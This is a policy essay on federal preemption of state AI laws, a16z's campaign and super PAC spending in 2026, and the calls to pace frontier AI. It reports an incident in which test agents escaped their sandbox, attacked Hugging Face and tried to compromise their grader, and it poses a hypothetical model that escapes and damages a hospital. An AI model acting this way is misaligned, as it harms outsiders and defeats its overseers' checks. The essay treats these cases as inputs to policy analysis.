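Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so judges must set aside a state law that conflicts with a valid act of Congress. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, as it did in 1978 for airline fares and routes.

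Congress can instead set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed but not undercut. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a seven-day deadline as a floor, New York's rule would survive and California's would not. If Congress made it a ceiling as well, seven days would apply in both states.

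The RAISE Act is the other major state law on frontier models. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

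Congress has passed no general law on AI development, so companies that dislike these state laws need other grounds to challenge them. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault 2025), written for a16z, notes that courts may strike down a state law that significantly burdens interstate commerce, even when Congress has not legislated on the matter. But courts are reluctant to do this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. An act of Congress would be much safer for the companies than a lawsuit.

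### The doctrine of regulating use

Perault had set out the firm's general position a week earlier, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He wants lawmakers to punish people who do harm with AI rather than regulate how models are built, just as the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but doesn't dictate how hammers are made. He also notes that Congress did not regulate the internet protocols that carry web pages and email, but anyone who used them to break the law was still responsible. Fraud committed with AI is already fraud, so he thinks rules about building models would add costs without adding protection.

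American law regulates how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because a bad design can kill people who use the product properly. It even lets people sue a hammer's maker if a manufacturing defect makes the head fly off and injure them. Internet protocols are a better comparison for AI models, since they are just as general in purpose and nobody could have listed their uses in advance. Their designers also left faults for others to fix. The original email protocol, for example, let a sender forge the return address, and engineers spent years adding checks to limit the resulting fraud. Society withstood that mistake, but people in AI safety doubt that it could withstand every comparable mistake in an advanced AI system.

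The doctrine is accompanied by an argument that differing state laws burden Little Tech, a16z's name for startups, more than large companies. Large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to these laws, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. If twenty states passed different laws and each cost a company $200,000 a year to follow, the total of $4 million would be 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40 per cent for one that takes in $10 million.

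That is a good argument against laws that treat all companies alike, but a weak one against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The sum also holds only if the twenty laws differ. If the states copied one another, a company could write one safety plan and send it to all of them.

Some state laws impose conflicting requirements. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is the clearest conflict the industry has named, but a16z's plan would not prevent it, because these are online safety laws and a16z would leave children's safety largely to the states.

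### Nine proposals for Congress

The firm later turned the doctrine into a legislative programme, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It contains nine proposals:

1. enforce existing law against harmful uses of AI;
2. protect children, with parental controls and protocols for users who talk about suicide;
3. guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks;
4. require developers to publish basic facts about their models;
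5. let Congress regulate development, and let states police harmful uses;
6. train workers and students;
7. invest in computing, data and energy;
8. fund AI research;
9. use AI to improve government services.

Under the first proposal, nobody could escape laws on fraud, discrimination or consumer protection by blaming the software. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps in those laws and get money and technical staff to bring cases. New laws would have to address "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. Companies could defend themselves against negligence claims by showing they had taken good-faith precautions suited to their size.

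The fourth proposal would require developers of base models, on which others build products, to disclose facts in something like a nutrition label. The label would list who made the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, its types of input and output, the languages it supports, and its terms of service or licence. Less powerful models would be exempt. a16z keeps the list short partly because the Constitution limits what government can force a company to say. Nothing on the list concerns safety, so a hospital, for example, would not learn from it how often a model had followed malicious instructions in a test.

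The firm separately suggests, as "one option", that a technical federal office measure models' dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. This is a notable concession from a firm whose co-founder had called the fear of hostile AI a category error. It is limited, however, because the roadmap doesn't require developers to submit their models or set out what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. The Commerce Department's centre already tests models when developers agree.

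On cyberattacks, a16z makes a more doubtful claim, that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it helps attackers and defenders alike. In the same passage, a16z warns that people with few skills will be able to mount attacks that only the most capable governments and criminals attempt today. More attackers can outweigh better defences. Suppose ten groups can attack a power grid and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. If AI improves defences enough to cut each group's chance to 0.2 per cent but also lets 1,000 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 86 per cent.

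The fifth proposal matters most for preemption. States would keep their powers over crime, consumer protection, civil rights and mental health, and would take the lead in areas such as insurance and education. Their courts would still hear tort claims. Only Congress would regulate AI development, but the roadmap proposes hardly any rules for it beyond the list of facts, so in practice very little law would govern how companies build AI.

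The split would also leave states free to pass many of the laws that irritate techno-optimists most. For example, New York could still pass its proposed law on estate agents' AI tools, which Dean Ball criticised, because that law regulates how AI is used.

The tone is much milder than that of Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which included a list of enemies. Here the firm calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one. It also wants government to do a great deal, including paying for research and perhaps setting up a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups access to computing power. Its main remedy for misuse is still to enforce existing laws, as Andreessen urged the police to do in June 2023. The audience probably explains much of the change in tone, because an extreme manifesto can attract followers, but passing a bill takes votes from people who would never sign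 one.

### A harm that comes before any use

The doctrine is hardest to apply when something goes wrong before a company has any customers. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. Without being told to, the model finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet and does $50 million in damage to a hospital's computers. The security incidents of summer 2026 make this example more plausible than it once would have seemed.

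Criminal law probably wouldn't reach the developer, because the main American law against hacking punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. The hospital could sue for negligence, which the roadmap would allow, a real change from 2024, when Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". But the lawsuit would come after the damage, and the hospital would have to show what a careful developer does without a law that defines this. Isolating the test machines properly, or having an outsider check them, might have prevented the accident. Rules requiring such precautions would regulate development, so the roadmap would bar states from imposing them, and a16z doesn't ask Congress to impose them.

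A defender of the doctrine could reply that the company was using the model when it ran the tests, so a law on use would apply. But every developer runs its models while building them. If that counts as use, lawmakers can regulate almost any part of development, and the doctrine gives developers little protection.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws by statute, executive order and agency statement. The table draws on two accounts Broadband Breakfast published in November 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

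| Measure | What it would do to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Block state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
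| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Not enacted |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat laws such as Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new duties on developers in three areas | Under revision, and may now let stricter state laws stand |

Perault had raised the idea of a temporary moratorium in February 2025, citing a bipartisan House task force that had discussed it. He thought a pause would give researchers time to gather evidence about both AI and its regulation. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but the House voted for ten years, which is a long time in AI. OpenAI did not exist ten years before the Senate vote. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium understates support for the idea, because senators had been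 negotiating a compromise until the day before. When the compromise collapsed, even the moratorium's main Senate sponsor voted to remove it.

The president then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. A president can't preempt state law by decree, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each stage, so the order pressured states instead. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

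The pressure may have had some effect even without a court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a milder law based on notices, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old one. But Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with the old act for two years and had already postponed it, so they might have rewritten it anyway.

Utah is a clearer case because the White House opposed a fellow Republican there. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once worked at Google, had proposed a bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it without dissent. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed. Fiefia ran against a sitting senator in the June primary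 and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he made an issue of money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to find terms that both parties could accept. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and extended a federal law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

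Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in SB 53. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate companies that use AI. Since transparency and incident reports are the core of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the bill's effect on those laws would depend largely on whether the word "new" exempts existing laws.

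Trahan changed course after the November elections. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. Her outline would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not published the full text, which will need to specify who decides which of two laws is more protective, because a state might demand faster incident reports than Congress but no audits.

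Schruers's industry association estimates that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also doesn't subtract the cost of any accidents that state laws would have prevented.

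From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what passes, so neither party can enact a federal AI law alone. State laws remain in force while the parties disagree. Money and access can help a16z and its allies block bills, but blocking bills does not give them the national standard they want.

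### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped to launch, was the main attempt to change who sat in Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Brockman gave the same amount, then withdrew from a second $25 million donation. Joe Lonsdale, the venture capitalist who had praised Guillaume Verdon's "cultural counterforce", also backed the PAC.

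The group supports candidates of each party through affiliates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) names two of them, Think Big and American Mission, and had counted spending in dozens of races by June. Building the Future, which was not formally an affiliate but acted as one, appeared near the end of the campaign. Their advertisements often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that presented a Republican congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 on the advertisement and Gober won his primary, but this does not mean that his voters endorsed preemption.

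Public First formed the opposing network, which is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". The two networks differ less than their advertisements suggest. According to a news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, both support some safeguards and protecting children online, and they disagree most about whether a federal standard should override state laws.

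Their biggest fight took place in Manhattan in June, when Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

People close to the race disagree about what the money did. Axios quotes a critic who thought Leading the Future's failure to celebrate showed that it knew it wasn't responsible for the result. Bores's supporters outspent the group by almost two to one, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hardly a vote for light regulation. The result may still have served the group's purpose, because lawmakers elsewhere learned that writing an AI law could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. If that deters some of them from writing bills, election results won't show it.

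The group also lost support because of its victory. OpenAI's employees protested after the Bores race, and Brockman then backed out of the second donation. Safety advocates became more active, and Public First's reported spending for the whole campaign was higher than its rival's.

### What the win rates hide

The two networks could both claim success in November. The figures in this table are Bloomberg's, as published by NDTV Profit.

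| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

A group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, so Leading the Future's much higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more effective. The following example uses the real totals but an invented split between safe seats and close races. One group backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in close races. It wins all the safe seats and one close race, for a total of 41 out of 48. Another backs 5 candidates in safe seats and 12 in close races, and wins 5 of each, for a total of 10 out of 17. The second group wins 42 per cent of its close races, compared with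 12.5 per cent for the first.

White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry nevertheless publicised a success rate of about 92 per cent. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party.

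Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, but lost its larger gambles. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises reporting by WIRED and TechCrunch, lists Republican defeats in Montana, North Carolina and South Carolina. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost a Senate seat even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

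Even these defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that November. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely withdrew from general elections after the primaries. If so, their November records would reflect earlier spending. Measuring what the spending achieved would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

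Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Public First can expect more support from some of the winners it backed, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

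### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $54 million to $140 million because some include pledges rather than only money received. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the group and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million. Bloomberg describes the same sum as committed, and donors can withdraw commitments, as Brockman did. Federal filings up to June showed a little over $75 million raised and $23.5 million spent. The group had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and just over $20 million after the election.

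Bloomberg's figures for the two networks add up to at least $117 million, while White's tracker lists $79 million in spending by AI super PACs. The tracker's figure covers House and Senate seats, whereas the networks' totals may include state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, and spending by their nonprofits. White also gives a combined figure of $250 million for crypto and AI groups. Crypto accounts for about $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the tracker's figure.

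Reported totals for the South Carolina race also differ, ranging from more than $2 million to $4.8 million. Some seem to include one affiliate and others several.

### Did voters care about AI?

Exit polls found widespread hostility to AI but differed on whether it decided votes. In the NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same poll 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one.

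A Republican polling firm, Cygnal, got a very different result. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

These findings are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who cares most about prices and second most about a nearby data centre could call the data centre a major factor, but would name prices if she could pick only one issue. The larger figures show that many people were worried, but the smaller one suggests that few would switch parties over AI alone. Buchanan's respondents still named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

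Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that day. But people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with frontier models, including electricity prices and the environment. A person could vote against a data centre and still prefer a single national law on AI safety. None of these polls included a question about preemption, so politicians who treat the results as a verdict on it are guessing.

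Some have already drawn that conclusion. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

### Ideology or investment

a16z's campaign can be explained by what its partners believe or by what they own. The financial explanation is simple. The firm invests in AI companies, including OpenAI. Its doctrine puts most of the legal responsibility on users, and its roadmap would give startups subsidised computing, open government data and easier access to federal contracts.

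The firm answers in its roadmap that, because its funds last 10 to 20 years, it needs products that people trust and markets that endure, and that a boom followed by a bust would hurt its investors as well as the country. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the firm wants to sell out quickly, but it doesn't address harm to people who are neither investors nor customers. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a startup that can either proceed carefully, for a certain return of $200 million, or hurry, for a 10 per cent chance of $3 billion and otherwise nothing. The fund prefers hurrying, which returns $300 million on average. If hurrying also creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion, it does $1 billion of harm on average, but the fund can't lose more than its $100 million, however long it waits for the return.

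There is also evidence for the ideological explanation. Andreessen made the same case against regulating AI in 2023, before Congress had a preemption bill to vote on. He and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, and less than half of it went to Leading the Future. Investors who cared only about AI rules might have divided their money more evenly between the parties, especially in a year when Democrats were likely to win.

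Preemption is an odd cause for admirers of Hayek. Someone who thinks central officials know too little should welcome fifty states trying different rules, and Fiefia defends state laws on those grounds, as "laboratories of democracy". a16z reasonably replies that companies usually sell the same model in California and Texas, so a Californian rule on development can bind Texans who had no vote on it. That justifies having one national rule, but not any particular level of strictness.

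A strict national law that exempted startups would help separate the two concerns. It would end the patchwork of state laws and spare Little Tech, so a firm that objected only to those problems should accept it. a16z's opposition to SB 53 and its short list of model facts suggest that it would reject such a law because it objects to regulating development itself. Either conviction or self-interest could explain that view, and here both would lead a firm to support the same law.

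Few techno-optimists have broken with the campaign in public. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October 2026 and said he would not donate again. He then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, so he may have objected to the group's politics more than to preemption. That month, Sam Altman criticized the results of AI political spending, saying it was clearly not working. Dean Ball supports preemption but has proposed pairing it with transparency requirements for the largest developers.

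The most expensive opposition came from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei is not usually counted among the techno-optimists, although he has written at length about the diseases AI might cure. Bloomberg describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, funded largely by technology money. Carson, who leads the Anthropic-backed network, called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

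## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

While a16z and its allies campaigned against state AI laws, the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for slower development. Techno-optimists were used to defending developers against outside calls to slow down, and now had to answer developers who said their own work was moving too fast.

### An attack, a letter and two essays

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated test environment. Without being asked to, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

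The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They thought AI research might soon be automated and that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

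On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The other was the July attack. He conceded that it had hurt no one and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

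1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said pacing did not mean halting. He thought the pause people had demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

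His first reason is open to dispute. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by Noah Smith on Noahpinion, summarises the argument. Ramez Naam, who favours broad access to AI, holds that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement takes more resources than the last, and that progress shows no sign of speeding up. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but it relied on internal data that outsiders can't check. Someone who agrees with Naam has less reason to seek a slowdown quickly, but would still need to address the July attack.

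Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
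3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A company that has built a significantly more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency can block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth element is the speed limit on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would exempt safety work, the law would cover only frontier companies, and Amodei gave no values for the capability levels.

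Amodei also wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and said that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The first position conflicts with a16z's, and the second with Dean Ball's proposal to shield certified developers.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began an experiment in which staff wait 14 days before using a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one.

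### How the techno-optimists answered

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous. "You guys are the frontier," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulation in return would look like blackmail.

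Sacks is right that a company can act alone, as Anthropic's delay shows, but doing so may only change which company leads. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. If two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but would least like to slow down alone, each will keep racing unless it has some assurance that the other will slow down too. If Sacks meant that the two companies should agree with each other to slow down, he was recommending something that may break antitrust law.

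The Institute for Progress took the letter more seriously. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now in case it has to slow automated AI research. They favour "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They also stress that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits. They think that with good preparation, AI might improve faster and spread more widely than it does today while people still manage the risks.

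This is a change of emphasis for IFP. *The Launch Sequence* had called for speeding up defensive technology. Fist and Khan also want a working way to slow AI development, though they do not want anyone to use it yet. Smith, who published their essay on his blog, says he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two, through engineered viruses.

Dean Ball may have moved further. Now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, he lectured at Harvard on 22 October about keeping humans in charge of the world. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* reports that he was willing to restrict information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps to nationalise the industry, though he preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation. That would differ greatly from his proposal for competing private verifiers. However, the report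 is hostile and the lecture was not a response to Amodei, so it is weak evidence of Ball's view on pacing.

Vitalik Buterin's position implies a sharper criticism of Amodei than Sacks made. Amodei admits that his strategy of setting a good example works better if Anthropic is the leading company. Buterin warns that laboratories trying to lead for the good of the world will treat one another as threats, and this warning applies to Amodei's strategy. Buterin's emergency plan, the "soft pause", would stop everyone's large AI chips equally, so it would not depend on the good intentions of whoever was ahead.

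The other main figures' views are less clear. The Indian Express collected reactions from across the industry after the first essay but did not quote Andreessen, Guillaume Verdon, Jason Crawford or Tyler Cowen, though they may have commented elsewhere. Their earlier positions are the best guide, and they suggest different responses. A waiting period inside the laboratory is a rule on development, and a16z opposes such rules on principle. Verdon wants no single company or government to control AI, so an agreement among a few companies and a regulator should alarm him. Crawford could welcome the evaluators but would have trouble with an agency that can block training. Cowen said in 2023 that he saw no prospect of an international agreement, which Amodei's third step requires.

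Some prominent executives took clearer positions. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but this was a smaller change of view than it seemed, since he had signed the pause letter in 2023. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but also wanted to spread AI faster and keep a handful of companies from controlling it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said shortly before the essay that AI laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

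### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Much of the opposition was about competition. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the laboratories that already have the most computing power and money. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that builds open-source AI, estimated that the institute's model was six months behind the leaders and feared that a freeze would keep it there.

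Whether he is right depends on who has to slow down. If only the leader halves its speed, a follower six months behind catches up in a year. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs twelve months to do what would have taken six, so the leader's advantage lasts longer. Bellamy was talking about an industry-wide freeze, which would be even worse for his institute. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it should let followers catch up, at least until they reach the frontier.

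Commentators have also questioned the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden newcomers more than a rich firm like Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown. Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the proposal may be sincere but argues that extra time would also give the leading laboratories a strategic benefit.

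The evidence on sincerity is mixed. A company that cared only about its own advantage would be unlikely to ask to remain open to lawsuits or invite states to pass stricter laws. But in *AI #191*, Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress to be weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He wrote that Anthropic's first attempts to explain the draft made things look worse, though he had a higher opinion of Amodei's later response.

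Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, raised a related worry about enforcement, objecting that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials with power to stop it. This is the old techno-optimist argument about corruption among those in power. It applies better to the power to block models than to a fixed waiting period, because a 60-day rule is easy to apply equally, while an official who decides whether safety has improved enough has much more room for favouritism or bad judgement.

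### Would China catch up?

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying only China would benefit. Andreessen and Cowen had made the same argument about competition in 2023.

Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, a six-month American lead would shrink to about four months when AI research was fully automated, and to as little as one month when nearly all white-collar work was. A twelve-month lead would shrink to about ten months and as little as seven, respectively.

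So the objection has some force against Amodei's plan, and a great deal against any American slowdown lasting years. The loss may be smaller than the figures suggest, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if frontier progress slowed. Amodei also wants stricter export controls on advanced chips, which would also slow China.

An agreement with China would remove the problem if both sides kept it. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, proposed a negotiated halt to training and releasing new models until both governments could ensure human control. Amodei is more cautious and says any deal must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a country that cheated would not gain a decisive military advantage.

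The first signs of cooperation with China were poor. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which reports that the newspaper called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later in September, however, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down, but it is easier to agree on than a limit that would require each country to let inspectors into its data centres.

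### Is coordination legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a pact among AI companies to improve their products more slowly is an obvious target. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

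A safety motive may not do much to protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that barred American engineers from bidding against each other on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was in the public interest, and an industry could not decide otherwise for itself. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down for safety would make a similar argument.

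Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as letting rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed other ways to structure safety talks.

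Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI and that this will delay improvements to paid subscriptions. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

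Those remarks don't prove that the companies made a deal. Altman was talking about starting work on safety requirements, which OpenAI could do alone. American courts require evidence of an agreement, since competitors may copy one another without conspiring. The companies may also jointly ask Congress for regulation, because the courts protect lobbying even for rules that would harm competition.

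The antitrust objection applies much more strongly to a private pact than to a law. If Congress ordered every frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying a statute, not conspiring. Techno-optimists who dislike both cartels and regulation have to choose between them, unless they think nobody needs to slow down.

### An accelerationist argument for pacing

Not everyone treats pacing and acceleration as opposites. On 22 September the essayist Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) with the technology publisher O'Reilly. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military training maxim meaning that people who rush make mistakes that lose them more time than they saved by rushing.

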